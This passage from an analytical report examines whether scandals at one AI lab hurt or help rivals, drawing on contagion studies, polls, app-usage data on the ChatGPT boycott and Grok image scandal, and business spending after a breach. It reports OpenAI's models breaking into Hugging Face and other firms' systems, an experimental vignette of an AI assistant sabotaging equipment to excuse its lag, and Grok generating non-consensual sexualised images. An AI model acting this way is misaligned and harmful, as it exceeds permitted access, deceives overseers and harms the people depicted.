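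Contagion was stronger in the fraud cases when the accusation was more severe, and in air crashes it seems to increase with the number of deaths. In *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found that rival airlines' share prices fell after large disasters and rose after crashes with few deaths. People may blame a small accident on the airline involved but take a disaster as a sign that any plane could crash.

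Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, tested whether passengers respond to a crash by switching airlines or by flying less. They compared the change in each other airline's share price with how much its market overlapped with that of the crash airline. Switching should help airlines with more overlap do better, while a drop in flying should lower the value of even those with no overlap. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both.

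How far a scandal spreads to competitors also depends on whether investors can blame particular people. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, examined 725 companies around 84 corrections of false accounts in 2004. They predicted that the damage would spread more within an industry when investors knew the company at fault well. It would spread less if that company had fired employees over the misconduct, or if the government was already investigating it, because investors could then blame individuals instead of the whole industry. The results broadly supported these predictions.

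A scandal at one company can do more harm to competitors with good reputations than to others. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Akbar, Ho and Truong (2025) studied 10,599 yearly observations of companies that had no environmental or social incident of their own between 2007 and 2019. When another company in the industry had one, companies with high ratings for social responsibility lost 3.2% more of their value than those with low ratings, and their sales growth and profitability also fell more. Akbar and colleagues argue that a scandal makes people doubt the whole industry's claims to be responsible, which does the most harm to companies that rely on such claims.

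The effect was larger when the culprit had been well regarded, and in industries that were competitive or sold standardised products. It weakened after two years. High ratings were still associated with higher value on average, so the finding does not mean that responsibility is a bad investment. The measure is crude because it records only whether an industry had any incident in a given year, so a minor scandal counts as much as a major one.

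### What the studies predict for AI labs

The leading AI labs are few and sell similar products, so an incident at one is more likely to send its customers to the others. If the U-shaped pattern holds for AI, the biggest winner from an incident at OpenAI should be a close substitute such as Anthropic. A company with moderate overlap, such as one that makes only an image generator, would fare worst, because it could come under the same suspicion as OpenAI without being able to replace most of what OpenAI sells.

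The Volkswagen scandal suggests that even the closest competitors can be hurt, because BMW and Mercedes-Benz also lost sales. But drivers who no longer wanted a German car could buy a similar one from another country, such as a Lexus. Businesses that came to distrust every leading AI lab would have no comparable alternative, which should limit how much one lab's incident hurts the others. If they distrusted only American labs, however, they could switch to Chinese ones, much as Chrysler benefited from Toyota's recalls.

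Whether rivals gain or lose from an AI incident could depend on its severity. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it resembles a crash with few deaths, after which rivals' shares tend to rise. An AI accident that killed many people might hurt every lab, and OpenAI's incidents would be more likely to hurt its rivals because it is so well known. If Akbar and colleagues' result applies to AI, a reputation for caution would not necessarily protect a competitor. The butter recall suggests that an incident could also hurt companies that sell products built on the responsible lab's model under their own names.

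These predictions are uncertain partly because the competitors in the studies were mostly innocent, or at least nobody had shown otherwise. In AI, Anthropic's own disclosure soon confirmed the suspicions of any customers who thought other labs shared OpenAI's problem, so contagion could be stronger than guilt by association alone would make it.

The 34.6% fall for German makes is also a poor guide to how many AI customers would quit. The fall was in new car sales, where every buyer makes a fresh choice. Most of a lab's customers already have a subscription, and many businesses pay two labs at once. Contagion would probably reduce new sign-ups more than it would increase cancellations.

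AI labs can compete strongly even though there are few of them. OpenAI's token prices have fallen steeply, which would be surprising if the labs faced little competition. If labs earn little on each new customer, they may gain less from a rival's scandal than companies in other concentrated industries do.

The U-shape describes investors' reactions to accounting fraud, and customers may react differently to a dangerous product. Nobody has measured the overlap between AI labs as Naumovska and Lavie did for software firms. Researchers have begun running experiments to test whether the public groups AI labs together as it did German carmakers, but the answer is still unclear.

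## Whether people blame one company or all of AI

In experiments, one AI system's bad behaviour lowers people's opinion of other AI systems. But the main experiments predate the incidents of 2026 and name no real AI company, and nobody seems to have shown that a failure at OpenAI lowers people's opinion of Anthropic. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, argues that the public treats AI as a single category, so a failure at one lab counts as evidence against them all, but he cites no sources for his survey figures.

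### Judging all AIs by one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two online experiments with American adults. Participants read about an office assistant that does calculations, searches for information and writes summaries. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software on company equipment to create an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupts its co-workers' work. In the other, it follows the standard procedure to install ordinary software. The assistant was an AI for about half of the participants and a human for the rest.

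Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were to do various wrong things, such as breaking the law despite orders not to. In the first experiment, which had 720 participants, the groups were chatbot assistants and human assistants in general. In the second, which had 684, the assistant was named Ezal, and the groups were AIs and humans in general.

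| Group (higher rating = more likely to do wrong) | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, people generalised from one chatbot to all chatbots and from one human assistant to all human assistants, with no statistically significant difference between the two effects. The double standard in the paper's title refers to the second experiment, where sabotage by an AI still damaged the reputation of AIs in general, but sabotage by a human barely changed people's opinion of humans.

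The effects were moderate. After controlling for the other factors, the assistant's behaviour explained about 13% of the variation in how people rated its group in the first experiment and about 6% in the second. The extra reaction to AIs in the second experiment explained about 4%. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely to do wrong than humans, so the double standard applies only to how much their opinion changed.

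Ezal's reputation also suffered far more than that of AIs in general. Ezal's rating rose by 2.79 points, and the damage to AIs in general was about two-fifths as large. A real competitor might suffer less than that, because the story didn't say which company had made Ezal, so participants had no particular company to blame.

Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans differ. They did not test this explanation, but *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) had already reported evidence for it from 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. That work predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the participants had much less experience with chatbots than people have now.

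In one experiment, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of care fell from 56 to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues found a gap of about the same size, a third of a standard deviation, in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in computing.

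They call this algorithmic transference. In another experiment, 502 participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people are (5.60 versus 4.46). This perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors.

The effect extended to trust. After reading about a failed child-protection algorithm in one county, participants rated their trust in another police department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7. Those who had read about a human failure rated their trust in a department that used a person at 4.02. Because everyone in these experiments read about a failure, some of the gap may reflect an existing dislike of police algorithms, and the gap doesn't measure how much trust the failure itself destroyed. Manoli and colleagues' design is better in this respect because it includes a story in which nothing goes wrong.

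Newer research on blame has not filled the gap in evidence about real companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide the fault in a lawsuit, first with the AI system among the parties they could blame and then without it. The comparison shows who takes on the AI's share of the blame within one case, such as the company that deployed it, but not whether a competitor suffers.

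### Opinion before and after the incidents

Americans already had a poor opinion of AI companies before the Hugging Face breach. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults in which about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The two polls asked different questions, but there is no sign in these figures of a collapse in public opinion.

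Other polls suggest that public opinion of AI worsened slightly at most. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In the same poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question began in March. Chance alone can produce a three-point difference between two polls of a thousand people each. Both polls came after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, so the rise between them doesn't measure the public's first reaction.

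Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, and that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. People also became more worried about AI and jobs during that year, so these changes are weak evidence of how any one incident affected opinion.

The largest recent change in public opinion of AI came as ChatGPT was becoming widely known, not after a scandal. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was 52% again in late June 2026, just before the breach.

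The summer may have changed what people worry about more than how much they worry. In a September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Before the incidents, people had worried more about misinformation and jobs. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May survey by the polling company Morning Consult in which only 20% saw a real risk that AI companies' products would end human civilisation. The two questions can't be compared directly, however, because a model could harm people without threatening civilisation.

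All these questions are about AI or AI companies as a group. If the answers became more negative, people might be blaming every lab, or they might be thinking mainly of OpenAI when a pollster asked about "AI companies". Only questions about named companies, asked before and after an incident, could distinguish these two explanations.

Laughlin reports net trust, the percentage of people who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it, for the year before the breach. Between April 2025 and April 2026, it rose by 6 points for Google's Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, but fell by 2.2 for OpenAI and 5.5 for xAI. The public evidently judged the labs differently, though it is less clear that incidents caused the differences. xAI had the Grok affair of July 2025, but net trust in Perplexity, an AI search company, fell almost as much, by 5.4 points.

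### Why distrust need not reduce use

Even if an incident lowers trust in every lab, customers may keep buying. Laughlin's average for ten AI brands fell from 12.1 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. Chatbot use kept growing over that period, reaching 49% of adults by April, up from 31% in May 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported more use and worse opinions in March.

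Business spending followed the same pattern during the months of the incidents. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), based on Ramp's payment records, found that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. The share had risen steadily since ChatGPT's launch, and it rose again in October, within weeks of the poll in which nearly three-quarters of Americans said AI companies were doing too little to prevent harm.

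People seem to judge AI's effects on their own lives separately from its effects on society. When Laughlin asked about the next five years, people who expected AI to improve their daily life outnumbered those who expected it to harm it by 7 percentage points. For privacy, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 24 points. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it.

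A simpler explanation, that the people who distrust AI are not the ones who use it, can't be the whole story, because young adults use AI more than older people and are also more pessimistic about it. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. The explanation is more plausible for businesses. Laughlin found that people earning at least $100,000 trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly by a margin of 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 distrusted them by 22. Managers who choose a company's AI supplier are probably more like the first group.

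Still, rising use doesn't prove that distrust is harmless, because growth can hide contagion. In three of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person. Those who read about the algorithm were less willing to apply for a public service that used an algorithm than the others were to apply for one that used a person, by 0.5 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. The experiments measured only stated intentions, and they concerned decisions that applicants could not control, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email can read the draft before sending it.

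A bad poll is weak evidence that a lab has lost sales. Distrust can spread widely from one company to others while almost no customers quit.

### What could help people tell companies apart

A lab can't have a reputation of its own among people who know nothing about it. In March and April 2026, according to Laughlin, 73% of American adults had no opinion of Anthropic, 80% had none of xAI, and 44% had none even of OpenAI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll, only 14% trusted Anthropic on a question where 30% trusted the US government. Unfamiliarity may also explain part of that result.

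Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* found that only Gemini and ChatGPT stood clearly apart from other AI brands. It describes AI as a utility that people use "without affection" and switch "without grief". Such weak loyalty should make it easier for competitors to win customers after an incident, but it also leaves them with little goodwill if the incident damages the whole industry's reputation.

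Knowing more about AI in general does not seem to make people less likely to generalise from one algorithm's failure to others. Longoni and colleagues gave participants a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who scored well generalised as much as those who scored badly. Participants did generalise less when they read that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. Their rating of how likely another algorithm was to fail dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer significantly higher than the rating for a person.

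A frontier lab would find it hard to say the same honestly, because the leading labs build similar models, and Anthropic and Meta have had incidents too. As with Volkswagen, customers might also think less of a competitor they know is innocent, in which case better information would not fully protect it.

A clear cause could keep the blame on one company if it points to the company's people. Longoni and colleagues compared three versions of a scandal over wrongly calculated benefits, in which the culprit was an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the likelihood of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Participants thought humans had made most of the decisions in the brand's case, which may be why they generalised less from it. If so, the August news that OpenAI's staff had overridden an alarm may have hurt OpenAI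 more, and its competitors less, than the July news of the breach.

Human supervision also reduced generalised blame. Participants rated the likelihood of another failure at 4.30 when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help, compared with 5.39 when an algorithm would act alone. A competitor could therefore gain by advertising that people check its models' work. But OpenAI had people on call too, and customers who know that might want evidence that the supervision works.

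Outside ratings could supply that evidence. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. But raters can only compare what they can see. Just Capital (2026) reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in nine areas such as AI governance and data protection, and found that they disclosed little. Ratings could even increase contagion if they revealed the same weakness at every lab.

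## Consumers: the ChatGPT boycott and the Grok image scandal

App data gives some idea of whether offended customers actually leave, which polls can't show. Two scandals broke within about two months of each other at the start of 2026. After OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, Americans deleted ChatGPT at several times the usual rate, and Anthropic's Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country. In the other scandal, Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people, but it gained users.

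### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the US government's classified networks. In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons on the narrower ground that current models are too unreliable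 to control them.

The next day, a Friday, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI reached its own deal for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and relied heavily on existing law to define the limits. Amodei complained that existing law permits too much.

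The dispute was over safety limits; no AI system had malfunctioned or hurt anyone. The boycott also had political motives. The campaign, QuitGPT, began in January, before the deal. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to political donations by OpenAI's leadership and to the company's government contracts. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* adds the use of similar AI tools by US immigration enforcement. Someone who deleted ChatGPT in March may have objected to surveillance, to Trump or to both.

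Anthropic had critics too. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies automation, accused the company of creating the problem by exaggerating what its models could do.

### The first week

The most quoted numbers come from Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February, compared with the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and by another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9%, compared with an average daily rise of 2% over the previous month.

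A rise of 295% means about four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. But few people delete any given app on an ordinary day. If one user in 1,000 normally did so, the figure would have risen to about four in 1,000. From Saturday to Tuesday, Americans deleted ChatGPT at an average of three times the usual rate.

Weekends distort the figures for daily use. ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but many people use it for work or school, so some of that fall probably happens every weekend. Compared with a week earlier, daily users were down by only 2%. Visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% below the previous week, but the dates Lee gives suggest that this figure compares a Sunday with a Monday. Claude's website visits rose by 6% over the same period.

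The fall in ChatGPT's US downloads also looks smaller over several days. Downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, which left them about 6% below Thursday's level.

Claude could gain so much while ChatGPT lost so little because Claude's audience was much smaller. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. In the break-even calculation, even a tiny *l*, the fraction of customers who leave, can therefore bring a small competitor a large gain.

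There is little sign in these numbers that the backlash spread to other chatbots. Gemini gained slightly, and the leading chatbot apps together grew in March. People who objected to the Pentagon deal evidently blamed OpenAI more than AI in general.

### OpenAI changes the contract

OpenAI announced new contract terms on Monday 2 March, three days after reaching its deal with the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Pentagon to rework the agreement. The original restricted monitoring of Americans' "private information", which did not include location and browsing data that the government could buy from brokers. The new terms also covered purchased data. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Altman admitted that the rushed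 announcement of the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The amendment brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance. It added nothing on autonomous weapons, and it prohibited only intentional surveillance of Americans, which leaves room for argument about data the military collects incidentally. The two sides had not formally signed it when Axios reported the change. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled explanations had only raised more doubts about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

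It's hard to say how much departing customers influenced the amendment, because Altman had also spent the weekend trying to answer thousands of questions from critics on X. The amendment didn't stop the uninstalls at first. *State of AI 2026*, another Sensor Tower publication (Huang, 2026), found that they peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at roughly three times their average.

### Three and six months later

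By Huang's count, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT in the US only from 1 to 5 March. Its gain in users lasted much longer. Apptopia estimates each app's share of the Americans who use a leading chatbot app on a given day. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series, gives these shares for the first four months of the year:

| Share of US daily app users | January | February | March | April |
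|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Claude | 1.5% | about 4% | 10% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by about 3.3 points in March, but it had fallen by about as much in February, and almost all of February came before the deal. It had been losing an average of 2.5 points a month since August 2025, and in April it lost only 0.6 points. The boycott therefore didn't visibly speed up ChatGPT's decline for more than a few days.

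In June, Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026) linked ChatGPT's loss of its majority to the Pentagon deal and other troubles, such as its new advertisements. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's worldwide share at 46.4% in May, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%. But EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* dates the start of the decline to September 2025 and stresses that Google can put Gemini into products people already use.

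Claude's gain is easier to see, though most of it can't have come from a net loss of users at ChatGPT. Apptopia estimates that the market grew by 5% from February to March. If February's daily users across all apps are set at 100, ChatGPT fell from 42 to about 40.6 and Claude rose from 4 to about 10.5, so ChatGPT's loss was only about a fifth of Claude's gain. More people may have left ChatGPT and been replaced by newcomers, but many of Claude's users used both apps. The share who did rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT.

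Apptopia also doubted at first that the dispute explained Claude's success. Claude had been climbing since late January, which Apptopia credited to better products and advertising. Huang reports that Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on US advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. Anthropic had also run a Super Bowl commercial that mocked the ads in ChatGPT.

But the daily jumps in downloads closely match the news, and Claude's daily users grew by 167% in March. Even Apptopia's head of research called this "a step function, not a trend line". The dispute probably introduced Claude to many people who had barely heard of it, and whether they stayed then depended on the product. Polling from that spring supports this, since about three-quarters of American adults still had no opinion of Anthropic.

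Six months after the dispute, most of the gain remained. In August Claude had 14.4% of US daily app users, up from 1.3% in December, according to Apptopia. The list of apps by then included Meta AI, without which Claude's share would have been about 17.5%, close to its May level. Claude's downloads had fallen 57% from their March high, as one would expect once the publicity faded. Its daily users were 12.4% below their June peak, but overall use of chatbot apps had dropped by a similar amount since May.

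OpenAI kept growing worldwide. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in late February, 1 billion in August and about 1.2 billion in November. Measured by visits instead of users, ChatGPT had lost little of its dominance. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT received more than 81% of all visits to six chatbots in September.

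### What the boycott's organisers counted

QuitGPT's own numbers are much larger than the app data can confirm. An early count was 700,000 people. The campaign claimed more than 2.5 million after the Pentagon deal and 4 million on its website by June. Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or shared news of the boycott on social media, so someone who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT would be counted.

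OpenAI has not published the number of cancellations, and uninstalls are a poor substitute because deleting an app doesn't end a subscription.

*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) puts the boycott's 2.5 million supporters at less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. It estimates that even if 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month. That is $120 million a year, or 0.4% of its $30 billion revenue target for 2026.

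That estimate could be too low, because the campaign targeted subscribers, who were probably overrepresented among those who left. ChatGPT had roughly 50 million paying subscribers by Alberto's count. If all 2.5 million supporters had cancelled a subscription, OpenAI would have lost 5% of its subscribers, which its executives would take seriously. The true number must be far lower, because QuitGPT counted supporters so loosely.

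Andrews reports Anthropic's statement that its paid subscriptions had more than doubled in 2026 by early March, but that includes two months of growth before the dispute. Lee's daily figures better isolate the dispute's effect. Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in its app rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, so at least some of the newcomers were willing to pay.

### The images made with Grok

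The Grok scandal began in late December 2025, when X users asked Grok's account to alter photos of real women and children to show them in bikinis, without clothes or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives about 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, of which about 23,000 probably showed minors. A researcher cited in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period.

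Authorities in Europe, India, Malaysia and the UK opened investigations, according to LexisNexis' *How Grok pushed deepfake "nudification" mainstream* (2026). The mother of one of Musk's children sued xAI. In the US, Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) found that Grok kept operating with little government intervention. X eventually stopped the Grok account from producing such images on the platform. But Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) found in February tests that the separate Grok chatbot still made them.

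The Grok image scandal was far more harmful than the Pentagon dispute, yet people did not abandon Grok. Kantrowitz (2026) reports that its downloads surged just as the news broke. Its share of US daily app users reached 15.2% in January, up from 1.6% a year earlier, and stayed at about that level in February. Musk boasted that Grok was generating 6 billion images in 30 days, several times a total that Google had announced for its own image model. The scandal may have attracted some users.

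Grok declined later, with its share slipping to 13.5% in March and its daily users falling by 28.2% between April and June, according to Apptopia. If the scandal had caused these losses, they should have started in January. Competition is a more likely cause, since the proportion of Grok users who also used Claude more than doubled between January and May.

Competitors made no obvious gains at the height of the scandal. Gemini's share was steady, Claude's was still below 2%, and ChatGPT's was falling. X's rival Threads had more daily mobile users than X by 7 January, but 9to5Mac's *Threads more popular than X on iPhone; Grok CSAM controversy intensifies* (2026) attributes that to months of growth. It's also unclear whether competitors tightened their own image rules in response, though any company whose tools already refused to undress strangers had little to change.

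The scandal didn't keep businesses away for long either. In October 2026, 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's payment records paid xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian attributes the growth to the company's coding tool, a popular AI agent and abundant computing power. Some companies may still have refused to buy because of the images, but they can't be identified from payment records.

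### Why ChatGPT's users moved and Grok's did not

Consumers probably responded differently to the two cases partly because different people were at risk. Grok's images mostly harmed people whose photos had been used by others. Many of these people may never have used Grok, so they would have had no subscription to cancel. The users who requested the images received them. The Pentagon deal, by contrast, raised the possibility of surveillance of Americans, and ChatGPT's American users could imagine being targets.

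Ease of switching only partly explains the difference between the two cases. Rutger Bregman, a historian who promoted QuitGPT, argued that boycotts such as the 2023 one against Bud Light succeeded because they had a clear target and customers had good alternatives. ChatGPT's users had good alternatives, and Claude had just made it easier to transfer the memory of past chats. But the Grok app is as easy to delete as ChatGPT. Switching was harder only for people who used Grok inside X, because avoiding it completely meant leaving a social network where their friends and followers were.

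Politics may have made a difference too. Many people who disliked Musk had probably avoided his products long before the scandal, so Grok had fewer users who might leave over it. ChatGPT had a much broader audience, and QuitGPT was already urging some of its users to leave.

The clearest difference between the boycott and the Grok scandal is that Anthropic had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms a day before OpenAI made its deal. Customers who objected could find an alternative in the news without researching several companies' safety policies. No competitor stood out in the same way during the Grok scandal, because a chatbot's refusal to undress a stranger in a photo happens in a private conversation and rarely becomes news.

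## Business customers and investors after the Hugging Face breach

Businesses did not leave OpenAI in visible numbers after its models broke into Hugging Face. The share of businesses in Ramp's payment records that paid OpenAI rose from 39.5% in June 2026, the last full month before the break-in, to 40.6% in October. Anthropic had more business customers by then, but it had taken the lead in the spring, before the breach.

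### Ramp's figures for 2026

Ramp changed its method in June, so its earlier and later figures aren't directly comparable. Using the new method, Ramp reported that OpenAI's share fell 0.1 percentage points in May to 39.5%, while Anthropic's rose 2.5 points to 41%. Those changes imply April shares of about 39.6% for OpenAI and 38.5% for Anthropic. Using the old method, Ramp had reported April shares of 32.3% for OpenAI and 34.4% for Anthropic.

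| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (old method) | 35.9% | 19.5% | −16.4 |
| February (old method) | about 35% | 24.4% | about −11 |
| March (old method) | 35.2% | 30.6% | −4.6 |
| April (old method) | 32.3% | 34.4% | +2.1 |
| April (new method, implied) | 39.6% | 38.5% | −1.1 |
| May | 39.5% | 41.0% | +1.5 |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | +2.9 |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | +3.8 |
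| August (revised) | 39.5% | 43.5% | +4.0 |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | +3.2 |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | +4.2 |

OpenAI's February share is approximate because Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* gives only the gap between the labs. The June figures, from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), are the best baseline for measuring the breach's effect.

The change of method accounts for about 7.3 of the 7.4 points between OpenAI's old April figure and its July figure, so a chart joining the two would misleadingly show a large gain around the time of its worst scandal. The same problem probably affects *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026), which compares the share of businesses paying for any AI in March (just over 50%) with the share in July (nearly 56%).

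Anthropic passed OpenAI in April by the old method and in May by the new one. It had been catching up for at least a year, from a share of 7.9% in April 2025 (VentureBeat, 2026).

Ramp also revises its figures for recent months. It first reported August figures of 39.8% for OpenAI and 43.8% for Anthropic, then lowered both by 0.3 points. Its sample grew from more than 70,000 businesses to more than 85,000 between June and October, which may explain the revision. Benaich warns that a change in the sample can move such a series even when customers' behavior stays the same.

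### After the disclosures

August was the first full month in which customers knew that OpenAI was responsible. July's figures are a poor measure of their reaction, because a business that paid OpenAI on 5 July counts as a July customer even if it cancelled on the 22nd. In August, OpenAI's share rose by 0.09 points and Anthropic's by 0.34, according to Ramp's first estimate. Both changes are about the size of the later revision or smaller, so they aren't reliable evidence of how customers reacted.

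Anthropic gained on OpenAI more slowly after the breach than before it. Its position relative to OpenAI improved by 4 points from April to June, or 2 a month, but by only 1.3 points from June to October, or about 0.3 a month. If the breach had driven customers from OpenAI to Anthropic, those gains should have sped up. But Anthropic's growth had already slowed before the breach, from 2.5 points in May to 1.4 in June, so the breach may not have caused the slowdown.

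Between June and September, Anthropic's adoption share rose 1.4 points and OpenAI's rose 1.1. These figures don't support Kitson's late-August report, based on Ramp's data, that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic so far that quarter.

OpenAI's revenue grew fast. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes Financial Times figures for annualised revenue, which scales up a short period's income to a full year. OpenAI's had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, and Anthropic's rose 38% between May and July, to $65 billion. The periods differ, and OpenAI's total includes revenue from millions of consumers, so these figures don't show which lab was growing faster among businesses. But they make it hard to argue that the breach hurt OpenAI's sales overall.

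Ramp's figures rule out a large loss of OpenAI customers over the breach, but not a small one. OpenAI's customers make up about 40% of the sample, so if 1% of them had left, its share would have fallen by 0.4 points, little more than the August revision. If 5% had left, as in the earlier example, the fall would have been 2 points, and OpenAI would have needed an unusual number of new customers in the same months to offset it.

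Customers could also have stayed but spent less. This matters because, according to Kharazian, 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the two labs' business revenue, and a cutback by a few of them would barely affect adoption shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% of spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Ramp's first figures showed a fall from $7,976 to $7,205 a month, but its index page later gave $8,568 for August and $9,568 for September. The fall may have appeared only because some of August's payments had not yet reached Ramp's records.

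A second set of card data does show a shift in the month of the breach. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic retook the lead in AI spending from OpenAI. The breach may not explain this shift, because most of July had passed before OpenAI admitted its role, and Anthropic had only recently been able to sell Fable again. Slash's data show no sign of contagion, since total spending on AI reached a new high.

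### The September disclosure

In another damaging admission, OpenAI said on 25 September that it had notified "dozens of third parties" whose systems its models might have harmed or entered without permission (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*).

In Ramp's weekly data, OpenAI's share of business spending on tokens fell from 44.2% in the week ending that day to 35.1% four weeks later, while Anthropic's rose from 51.3% to 60.5%. This shift looks at first like a sharp reaction.

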